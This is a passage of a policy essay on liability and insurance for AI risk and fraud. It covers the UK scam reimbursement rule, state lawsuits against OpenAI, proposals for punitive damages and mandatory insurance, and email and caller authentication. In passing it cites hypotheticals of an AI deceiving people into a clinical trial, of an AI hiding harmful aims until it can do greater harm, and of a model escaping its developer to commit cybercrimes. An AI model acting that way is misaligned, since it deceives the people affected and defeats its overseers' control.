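Banking offers better evidence that liability changes behaviour. Anderson and Moore compared card fraud in the United States and Britain. When an American customer disputed a transaction, the bank had to refund it or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure, so the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud.

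Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. Bank staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously became careless. The two countries' banks surely differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove this explanation, but it does show that a bank's spending on security is a poor measure of how well it protects customers. Anderson and Moore draw on an older legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

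Britain has since applied the principle to scams in which criminals persuade people to send them money. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The change was larger for receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing before, even though they had given the scammers accounts.

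Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, examined the rule's first year. The value of scams covered by the rule was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. Losses fell most at firms that had previously had the highest fraud rates.

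Interviews with the firms suggest how the rule contributed. One firm, which had not reimbursed victims under an earlier voluntary code, said the new costs led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then began using machine-learning models to spot scams, delaying risky payments and checking incoming money more closely. Firms that already reimbursed most victims more often said the rule had sped up existing plans.

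Frontier Economics could not determine how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to all firms at once and other things influence fraud. The first year's figures also miss many investment scams, which victims may take 18 months to report. Still, new spending was greatest where the rule had increased a firm's liability most, which is good evidence that the rule had some effect.

The rule's net benefit is less certain. Extra fraud controls and administration cost the firms £44 million to £56 million a year, so the £73 million fall leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. But scammers moved to payments the rule does not cover, such as international transfers. If the rule caused the entire rise in international scams, that adds £39 million a year in losses. Scams not yet reported might add £18 million in benefits. Including both puts the result between a loss of £4 million and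 a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks a net benefit is likely, because scams would probably have grown without the rule, partly through scammers' use of AI.

Critics had also predicted that customers would become reckless once they could expect refunds. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports no evidence of this. The regulator's figures (2026) show that, in the rule's first 18 months, firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care. However, a survey cited in the evaluation found that only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and the rest could not have taken more risks because of it.

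Banks are unusually well suited to this kind of liability. They can pay, courts and regulators can find them, and every transfer must pass through them. Each loss is also small enough that a bank can learn from it and improve its controls. These conditions still hold when scammers use AI. A bank has the same reason to stop a suspicious payment whether a person or a language model persuaded the customer to make it. The main weakness is that scammers often reach victims through social media and telecoms companies, which pay none of the reimbursement.

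### Suits against AI developers

Lawyers are now testing how far liability extends to AI companies. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence against themselves and others. Florida had already sued in June, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits.

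The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). This may spare them the difficulty that defeated Mexico. A state that accuses a company of misleading the public about safety is suing over the company's own conduct, so it need not prove that the company meant to help a violent user. The Sandy Hook families took a similar approach when they sued Remington over its advertising.

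OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants rules for the whole industry. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued. The suit may have hastened that decision, but bad publicity or the prospect of new laws may have too. No court has yet ruled on the eight states' claims, so we know that states can bring such cases but not whether the cases make chatbots safer.

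People harmed by AI can also sue for negligence, but they must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a developer that did all the standard safety tests would probably escape liability, even if it knew that users could get around its safeguards. He compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would likewise examine the developer's tests, but not whether the model should have been released at all.

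Negligence may be somewhat stricter than this suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 US case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer might similarly be at fault for skipping a cheap and effective safeguard that its competitors also skip. That does not help when no adequate safeguard exists, the situation that worries Weil most.

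### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms even if they had been careful. US courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under strict liability, a developer that could not make a model safe enough would have a reason to delay its release, even if the model had passed the standard tests.

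Strict liability alone does not solve the judgment-proof problem, because a bankrupt company cannot pay damages under any rule. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, in which an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the larger risk. In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and the system tricks people into taking part. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The court would compensate them for their injuries and also punish the company for using a system that would deceive people.

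Suppose the firm in the earlier example has twenty near misses for every catastrophe, and the $50 million measure halves the risk of both. The measure then cuts the yearly chance of a near miss from 20% to 10%. If each near miss costs the firm $5 billion in punitive damages, the measure saves it an expected $500 million (10% of $5 billion). That equals the expected harm the measure prevents, so the firm now has the right incentive. If near misses were no more common than catastrophes, punitive damages would add only $25 million to the measure's value to the firm.

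The proposal therefore depends on frequent near misses. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they could cover harms up to ten times that loss. Weil also recognises that a capable AI system with harmful aims might behave well until it had a chance to do much greater harm, so the most dangerous systems might produce the fewest near misses.

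Even with frequent warnings, a court would have to estimate both how likely a catastrophe had been and how much damage it would have done. If it overestimated either number tenfold, the award would be ten times too large. Weil wants researchers to develop better methods for these estimates. US constitutional law also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few would be lawful if their ratio to compensation exceeded single digits. A near miss that did $10 million of damage could then rarely support a punitive award of more than about $90 million.

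Heavy penalties for near misses could also discourage companies from recording them. The organisations James Reason considered safest learned from small failures, but an AI company's notes on such failures might be used as evidence against it. Laws could require companies to report incidents and protect those that do so promptly, though too much protection would weaken the deterrent. Companies might also concentrate on preventing the visible incidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect rarer failures with different causes.

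Hyperdimensional doubts that liability gives companies much incentive to prevent extreme events, because managers tend to put such risks out of their minds. The essay also warns that broad liability could slow innovation, and favours contracts in which AI companies and their customers agree in advance who pays for which harms. Such contracts could work well between a software supplier and a hospital. They are less helpful to an injured person who never signed one, although the essay suggests that they could include compensation for third parties. It accepts that contracts alone are unsuited to catastrophic risks.

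Weil responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that liability seriously burdens developers only when a new system's expected harm approaches its benefits, which is when they ought to slow down. This argument is persuasive if courts estimate harm fairly accurately, but less so if developers must prepare for a few enormous and unpredictable verdicts. Developers also cannot charge everyone who benefits from their work, so making them pay for all of the harm might discourage some useful products.

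The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was a different compromise. It capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident and made it easier for victims to claim compensation. Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage an accident could do. Weil thinks such a cap is unsuitable for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not how to do the same for an advanced AI system. Requiring AI developers to carry insurance could raise the amount they can pay, if insurers will sell it.

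Liability also has gaps that no change in damages would fill. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil observes that companies would still spend too little on safety research that their competitors can copy. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and the threat of damages may have little effect on officials who respond mainly to political pressure.

### Who can be sued when the model was downloaded?

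After someone misuses an open-weight model, a victim might sue the criminal, whoever removed the safeguards, the website that distributed the model, a business that built a product on it, or the original developer. The criminal may be untraceable or poor, and the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous. The website can argue that it offered a general service to everyone, much as Cox did.

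Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable even if someone had modified the model. A claim of aiding and abetting would probably fail, because a developer that releases a model to everyone is not singling out criminals to help. A claim that the release itself was negligent or abnormally dangerous seems more likely to succeed, but a court would still have to decide whether the later modification broke the causal link between the release and the harm.

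Weil warns that a victim who wins in court may find the judgment hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country. This matters because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments could help. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

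The prospect of being sued might persuade a developer to test a model more thoroughly or to keep its weights private. But nobody can recall models already in circulation, so for those models liability can only influence the people and companies later in the chain.

Some of those companies can both pay and prevent harm. A hospital that uses an open-weight model can check its advice, and a bank can delay a suspicious payment. A DNA supplier can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and liability for an attack would give it a reason to. Duties to take these precautions work whichever model a criminal used. But neither a DNA supplier nor an AI developer could pay for a pandemic, so the law would have to require screening instead of relying on damages after an attack.

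## Can insurers make AI companies more careful?

An insurer that covers a company's accidents saves money when the company has fewer of them. It can charge careless customers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. Insurers seem to have made some dangerous industries safer this way, particularly where accidents were rare and very costly and each insurer had a few large customers. They could do the same for AI, but in 2026 many were removing AI coverage from their policies, and the worst losses would be far more than they could pay.

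### How insurance changes a firm's incentives

An insurer collects a regular payment, the premium, and in return pays some or all of the damages a customer owes to others. The customer then has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. Anderson and Moore saw this problem, called moral hazard, in British banks, which grew careless when their customers bore the cost of card fraud.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes several ways insurers can make their customers more careful. They can make the customer pay the first part of each loss, charge safer firms less, require particular safeguards, carry out inspections and reject claims from customers who broke the terms. Monitoring can also work well. Trout cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already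 safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

Insurers also pay for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, because a few large insurers can agree to share the cost far more easily than millions of drivers can.

The firm from the earlier liability example shows what pricing can do. It is worth $5 billion and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, which a safety measure costing $50 million a year would halve. Without insurance, the measure saves the firm only $25 million a year, so the firm does not adopt it. Suppose the law requires the firm to carry $20 billion of cover, and the premium equals the insurer's expected payout:

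premium = yearly chance of disaster × amount of cover

The premium is then 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million a year. If the insurer can verify that the firm has adopted the measure, the premium falls to $100 million. The firm now saves $100 million by spending $50 million.

If the insurer instead sets premiums by revenue alone, being more careful doesn't lower the firm's premium, so the firm again has too little reason to do it. The firm also has no reason to buy this cover voluntarily. A $100 billion disaster would bankrupt it with or without $20 billion of insurance, so the insurance would protect only the victims.

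### Trout's two-step framework

Cristian Trout proposes two steps for judging whether insurance will reduce harm despite moral hazard. The first is to identify what already makes firms less careful than they should be. If nothing does, insurance can only add moral hazard. The second is to ask whether insurers will have the means and motive to correct the problem.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain if governments required AI developers to buy insurance. Trout finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it.

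Trout identifies several problems in AI that insurers could help correct. Developers are racing for a market that may have few winners, which encourages them to spend on new abilities rather than safety. A company that pays for safety research also helps competitors who paid nothing. An accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would hurt the whole industry, so each company would like the others to pay for preventing it. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

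Trout thinks judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, matters less, at least for the largest companies. Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover. Google or Microsoft could pay that much themselves, so insurance would add little to what they stand to lose, though it would add more for a start-up.

The case for insurance is strongest for rare disasters that harm bystanders. Trout's example is an AI model that escapes its developer's computers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The case is weakest when a product harms its buyers, because they can switch to a competitor.

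Insurers also have the most reason to make an effort when potential losses are large. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. In pollution studies that Trout cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution had little benefit or even increased harm, while insurance against large accidents, such as leaks from waste storage tanks, reduced harm. An inspector can check a tank for corrosion, but no comparable inspection exists for most of the ways an AI model might cause a disaster.

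### Fires, factories, reactors and terrorism

Fire insurance is one of the oldest examples of insurers making their customers more careful. Philadelphia grew tenfold in the 1700s, and the cost of fires grew with it. According to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), insurers responded by rewarding brick construction, teaching fire prevention and improving firefighters' equipment. The owner of a brick house gets nothing for protecting the houses next door, but an insurer that covers the whole street saves money on all of them. An insurer of several AI developers would similarly benefit from safety research that all of them could use. The reasoning is sound, though Trout doesn't estimate how many fires the insurers prevented.

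In the 1910s, American states began requiring employers to compensate injured workers regardless of who was at fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and factory injury rates fell by 50% between 1926 and 1945. Machinery, trade unions and the mix of jobs also changed in those years, so insurers were responsible for at most part of the fall. But the law gave them a good reason to prevent injuries, because they could not save much by arguing in court about who was to blame. Injuries were also common enough for insurers to tell which workplaces were dangerous.

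Nuclear power is closer to the AI case because its accidents are rare and potentially enormous. No insurer would cover the first commercial reactors until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Under the current system, a plant's operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. Together, these provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

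The government provided the second layer until the shared contributions replaced it. These contributions give every operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. Safer operators do not get a lower rate on the contributions, but they do on their private insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides that insurance, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find.

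Trout also argues that insurers judged the danger better than the government did. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant one incident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200 years. Trout says the insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right.

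American commercial reactors have had only one major meltdown since then, at Three Mile Island, so the insurers' figure can be right only if it included much less severe incidents. If the government was counting only meltdowns, the two estimates measured different things. Trout makes a stronger case that insurers could put a usable price on a danger with very little data. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen more than tenfold, and Trout credits insurers with a good part of that drop. But those plants also had a government regulator that could shut them down.

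Terrorism cover shows what happens when insurers overlook a risk. Before September 11, 2001, many policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks that day cost insurers $32.5 billion, and insurers quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Large building projects and commercial aviation then stalled, because banks often refused to lend without the cover.

Congress responded with a programme that shares insurers' largest terrorism losses. The programme restored terrorism cover, but the government charges no premium and recovers money only after an attack, at a flat rate. Trout cites evidence that insurers took less care under this programme than under comparable ones abroad.

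Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they know they are covering it, even if they are very unsure how likely it is, but do badly with dangers they have not thought of. AI catastrophe falls between these cases because experts have described many ways it could happen, but ordinary policies may cover some of the losses without insurers having priced them.

### The warning from cyber insurance

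Cyber insurance is a less encouraging but in some ways closer precedent. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that in more than two decades it did little to make customers safer. They expect insurers to struggle even more with many kinds of AI risk.

Cyber insurers began with very little data. American companies had to report thefts of personal data but could keep most other incidents secret, so early policies covered little besides those thefts. Insurers later built up their own records, but attackers changed tactics. A surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. AI incidents often go unreported too, and the victim of an attack may never learn that the attacker used AI.

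Trout replies that every new risk starts without data, and that AI is easier to study than a reactor was because testers can attack a working model cheaply. That is a good answer for a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices, since a tester can ask it thousands of questions and the insurer already knows roughly what a refund or lawsuit costs. The argument is weak for an engineered pandemic, because testers can measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but not how many people will try to build a weapon, how many will succeed or how far the disease will spread.

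Cyber insurers also found it hard to tell which customers were secure. They relied on long questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. They therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and better security earned little or no discount. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing customers to competitors that asked for less.

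According to Trout, insurers have begun to solve this problem by scanning customers' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host them. Trout adds that even crude premiums can discourage reckless growth, because a developer that deploys more AI pays more.

Scanning is an improvement, but it detects flaws such as unpatched servers and can't show whether an AI model will deceive its users. To judge that, an insurer would need access to unreleased models and internal test results, which a developer can refuse to give if another insurer will cover it anyway. Premiums set without this information might slow the industry as a whole, but they would give no company a reason to be safer than its competitors.

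Insurers were also unsure which safeguards to demand, because they had little evidence about which ones prevented the most losses. Many required firewalls and a second proof of identity at login. Trout replies that insurers have since agreed on several requirements, including the second proof of identity and software that monitors individual computers for intruders. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further and credits cyber insurers with raising security standards across industry. But insurers can agree to require a safeguard without evidence that it reduces losses.

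There is even less agreement about AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, cyber insurers took many years to settle on a few basic requirements, and AI developers release new models every few months.

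Cyber losses can also hit many companies at once, because they use the same software. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and more than twenty would be very unusual. If all the losses come from one shared flaw, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but only an insurer with huge reserves could survive the bad year. Many businesses rely on the same few AI models, so AI losses could follow this pattern.

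Insurers have responded by limiting what they cover. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, puts American cyber insurance claims at about $3 billion in 2023, a small fraction of what cyber incidents cost.

Trout agrees that spreading such losses among customers works badly, but sees an opportunity in this, because an insurer that cannot rely on averages must study how a disaster could happen and make its customers prevent it. Nuclear insurers did this, but they had agreed to cover the risk under a scheme the government designed. An insurer that is free to exclude a catastrophe from its policies will usually find that easier than preventing it.

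After a break-in, the lawyers whom cyber insurers provide sometimes stop investigators from recording or sharing what went wrong, because the people harmed could use the findings in court. This lowers the customer's legal costs but leaves the weakness in place. It also deprives insurers of the data they need to learn which safeguards work.

Trout accepts this criticism and doubts that the market can fix the problem alone. Trout proposes requiring companies to disclose incidents and making developers pay for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, so that they gain less by hiding evidence. Schwarcz and Wolff also favour disclosure, and both sides praise a 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to report on their safeguards. The two sides differ less than they seem to, because Schwarcz and Wolff mostly predict what insurers will do if left alone, while Trout describes what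 insurers could do under better laws. The record so far supports Schwarcz and Wolff's prediction.

### Insurers pull back

By November 2025, three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025). WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. AIG said it only wanted the option to use its exclusions and had no immediate plans to do so.

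Other insurers did use their exclusions. In August 2026, Rosanes counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force (*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, 2026). No insurance product with standard state approval replaced the missing cover. By September, thousands of general business policies included an exclusion written by ISO, which drafts standard wording for American insurers (Rosanes, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, 2026). Most insurers still had no wording on AI, so customers may not find out whether they are covered until they make a claim (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026).

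Allen (2026), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that this retreat could hurt the economy by making businesses slower to adopt AI.

If insurers stop covering AI, some companies might become more careful, since they would have to pay for their own mistakes. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that losing cover could push companies towards stronger safety standards, which would make AI insurable again. That could happen where a company knows it has lost its cover and could afford to pay damages. But Kenneally thinks many companies do not know they have lost it, and a company that would go bankrupt anyway has little more to lose without insurance.

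These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also have trouble finding enough cover. In the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Insurance had already not covered all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026).

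Companies list every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is more credible as a statement about the limits of insurance. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, 800 times the $20 billion that Trout considers the most a company can insure. Existing policies also typically exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover several of the disasters that worry experts most.

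Allen proposes four policies to speed up the adoption of AI by building a robust American market for AI insurance. Such a market would help businesses that have lost their cover for everyday mistakes, but it would not make a pandemic insurable.

### Mutuals, mandates and government backstops

Trout's preferred solution is a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. AI developers would pay into a common fund and cover one another's losses. If five equal members shared a $20 billion loss, each would pay $4 billion, so each would have a strong reason to check on the other four. The mutual could also pay for safety research that no member would fund alone. According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals.

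A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would have unusual difficulties. Its members would be fierce competitors, reluctant to show one another unreleased models, so it would need independent inspectors who kept each member's secrets. The members might also agree on rules that suited all of them but didn't protect anyone else. The largest companies may prefer to insure themselves through a subsidiary, known as a captive, which is cheaper for them but not independent enough to restrain its parent.

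A legal mandate would force companies that do not want insurance, such as the $5 billion firm in the example, to buy it. Trout recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophes, requires large amounts of cover and does not accept captives. If no mutual formed, the government could make insurers run a joint company. With only one insurer, a developer could not escape an inspection by switching insurers, but the insurer's mistakes would affect every developer. If it relied on a poor safety test, the whole industry would prepare for that test. This is the kind of common-cause failure that weakens layered defences.

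An insurance mandate is useless if nobody will sell the required cover. A government backstop, in which the state pays for losses above a set level, can persuade insurers to offer cover by limiting their potential losses. *Public-Private Partnership Approach to a Federal Cyber-Insurance Backstop* (2024), from the American group Business Executives for National Security, recommends a backstop for cyberattacks modelled on Pool Re, Britain's terrorism reinsurance scheme. It recommends relying mainly on private insurers, at no net cost to taxpayers. FDD (2025) suggests that Congress create a cyber backstop when it renews the US terrorism insurance programme, which expires in 2027.

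A backstop does not by itself make anyone more careful, and it may make them less careful if the government charges too little for it, as the terrorism programme suggests. Governments would probably help after a catastrophe anyway, so Trout argues that they should at least set terms beforehand and get something in return. The terms should include a charge that rises with risk, though governments have found such charges hard to set. If public money takes over at too low a level of losses, insurers have too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

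Private investors could take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* discusses. Buyers of these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Like insurers, they would need an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

The cheapest option is to make insurers work out what particular disasters would cost them, as the terrorism programme already does. A regulator might ask each insurer to estimate its losses if a widely used AI model failed everywhere for a week, or if criminals used AI to disable a large cloud provider. Insurers would then discover risks they had covered without meaning to. Trout concedes that, on its own, this exercise would probably lead them to exclude more risks from their policies.

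The exercises still make sense as a first step, together with compulsory incident reporting. They cost little, and they would show how much cover a mandate could realistically require. A narrow mandate could follow, with cover provided by a mutual if developers will form one, and a priced backstop above it. Nuclear power is the best precedent for this combination, but its safety record also depended on a strong regulator.

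### Criminals and downloaded models

Most of insurers' successes involved accidents. Trout expects insurance to reduce only accidents, because people can't insure their own crimes, and writes that "Insurers will never replace the police." A developer could insure itself against claims that it carelessly helped a criminal, but criminals adapt, which would make the risk hard to price, as it did with hacking. Insurance can also attract crime, since kidnappers and ransomware gangs may prefer victims whose insurers will pay.

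Insurers have even less influence over open-weight models, because raising a developer's premium or ending its cover doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Mandatory insurance could make a developer pay for the added risk before releasing a model, but the requirement would be as hard to enforce against Chinese developers as a court judgment would be.

As with liability, businesses that criminals attack or need to use are easier to influence. An insurer can require a hospital to keep offline backups or a DNA supplier to screen orders, much as cyber insurers now require a second proof of identity at login. An inspector can verify most of these conditions without understanding how AI models work.

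## Which proofs of identity and origin still work when AI can imitate anyone?

Cyber insurers ask the companies they cover to require a second proof of identity at login, because anyone can use a stolen password. AI creates a similar problem for voices, faces and writing styles, which people use to recognise one another. A caller who sounds like the finance director may be a criminal using AI to imitate the director's voice from a short recording. The proofs that still work depend on something an imitator doesn't have, such as a secret key or control of a phone number. They show where a message came from, but not whether it is honest. Most of them spread only after a powerful company or regulator insisted on them.

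### Spotting fakes and proving the genuine

A detector looks for ways in which fakes differ from genuine recordings, such as odd breathing in a cloned voice. Better imitation shrinks these differences. If half of the recordings are fake, the share that a detector can classify correctly is at most:

(1 + *d*) ÷ 2

Here *d* measures how much the two kinds differ, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. At 0.9, the best possible detector is right 95% of the time. At 0.2, it is right 60% of the time, and at 0 it does no better than a coin toss.

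Authentication still works against AI imitation because it checks whether the sender holds something that only the real sender should have, such as a secret key, not how convincing the message is. Even a perfect copy of a director's voice doesn't contain the director's key. But authentication helps less when most genuine messages carry no proof, because recipients can then infer very little from a missing proof.

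### How a digital signature works

*Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) describes a digital signature as a way for one computer to prove to another where a login, message or piece of software came from. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. The signer's computer reduces the message to a short code and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Changing one comma in the message changes the code, so the check fails.

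A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The recipient must also know whose key it is. On the web, companies called certificate authorities sign statements that a key belongs to a particular site. Signatures are secure only if working out a private key from its public key takes far too much computing to be practical. RSA, an older family of signatures, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. P-256, a widely used newer method, relies on the difficulty of a problem about points on a curve.

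### Email, one message at a time

Email's basic protocol lets senders put any address in the From line, but three standards now make that line harder to forge.

Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the bank publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and Gmail checks that the delivering server is on the list. But Gmail chooses which domain's list to check using a return address that the customer never sees. A criminal can put their own domain in that address and still write the bank's address in the From line.

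With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the bank's server adds a digital signature that names the bank's domain as the signer, and Gmail looks up that domain's public key to check it. The signature usually survives forwarding, but SPF does not, because a forwarded message arrives from a different server. The signature will break if a mailing list adds a line at the bottom of the message.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties these checks to the address the customer sees. SPF or DKIM must pass for the domain in the From line. For messages that fail, the bank publishes an instruction to deliver them anyway, treat them as spam or reject them.

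| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own statement | Passes for the bank | Passes for the bank | Passes |
| A criminal's email with the bank's address in the From line | Passes for the criminal's domain | Passes for the criminal's domain | Fails |
| A criminal's email from a lookalike domain | Passes for the lookalike | Passes for the lookalike | Passes |

Language models don't change any of these results. A model can write a flawless email in the bank's style, but it can't add a server to the bank's list or sign with the bank's key. A criminal doesn't need to do either, because they can register a domain with a similar name and correctly authenticate email sent from it.

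Many senders ignored the standards until the largest mail providers required them. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication, and its *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* credits that rule with a 75% fall in the unauthenticated messages Gmail users received. From February 2024, Google and Yahoo set stricter rules for bulk senders. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. In November 2025 Google stepped up enforcement, which includes rejecting messages outright.

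Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's figures for the first year. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a fall of 265 billion in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same change, about 140 billion unauthenticated messages remained. These figures measure senders' compliance rather than the fall in fraud, since a spammer who authenticates a lookalike domain also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages.

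Authentication still helps against such spammers, because a mail provider can judge a domain by its past behaviour once it knows that nobody else is using the name.

### Chip cards and the move to online fraud

A payment card's magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a copy works as well as the original. A chip holds a secret key and uses it to compute a new code for each purchase, so a thief who records one code can't reuse it.

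Britain introduced chip cards in the mid-2000s. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, and its predecessor put losses from counterfeit cards at about £130 million in 2004. Losses rose to £170 million in 2008, as criminals used copied magnetic stripes in countries where shops did not yet read chips, and then fell to £16 million in 2018. Over the same years, losses from remote purchases, where no machine reads the chip, rose from £151 million to £328 million and then to £506 million. Former counterfeiters can explain only part of this increase, because online shopping was also growing quickly. But the chip clearly protected only the purchases that used it, and AI gives criminals more ways to exploit the rest, such as persuading a cardholder by phone to read out the card number.

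### Signed phone calls

American phone companies sign caller ID under a pair of standards known as STIR/SHAKEN, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires. The carrier where a call starts signs a statement about the caller's number, and the carrier that delivers the call checks the signature. The statement has one of three attestation levels:

- **A:** the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number.
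- **B:** the carrier knows the customer but has not confirmed the number.
- **C:** the carrier only knows where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

Large carriers had to start signing calls by June 2021, but the effect on robocalls has been modest. YouMail, a company that blocks them, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion robocalls in 2019, 50.5 billion in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, though better call blocking and action against rogue carriers probably contributed too.

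One reason is that older telephone equipment drops the signature. TransNexus, which sells software to carriers, found that fewer than half of the calls it measured in 2024 still had one on arrival. Another is that the statement is only as reliable as the carrier's checks. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls from an AI clone of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed a local political figure's number, and the carrier, Lingo Telecom, had given them an A. Lingo later paid a $1 million penalty and agreed to check its customers more carefully. Caller authentication did not stop the calls, but a signature does identify a company that regulators can fine.

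### Passkeys against phishing

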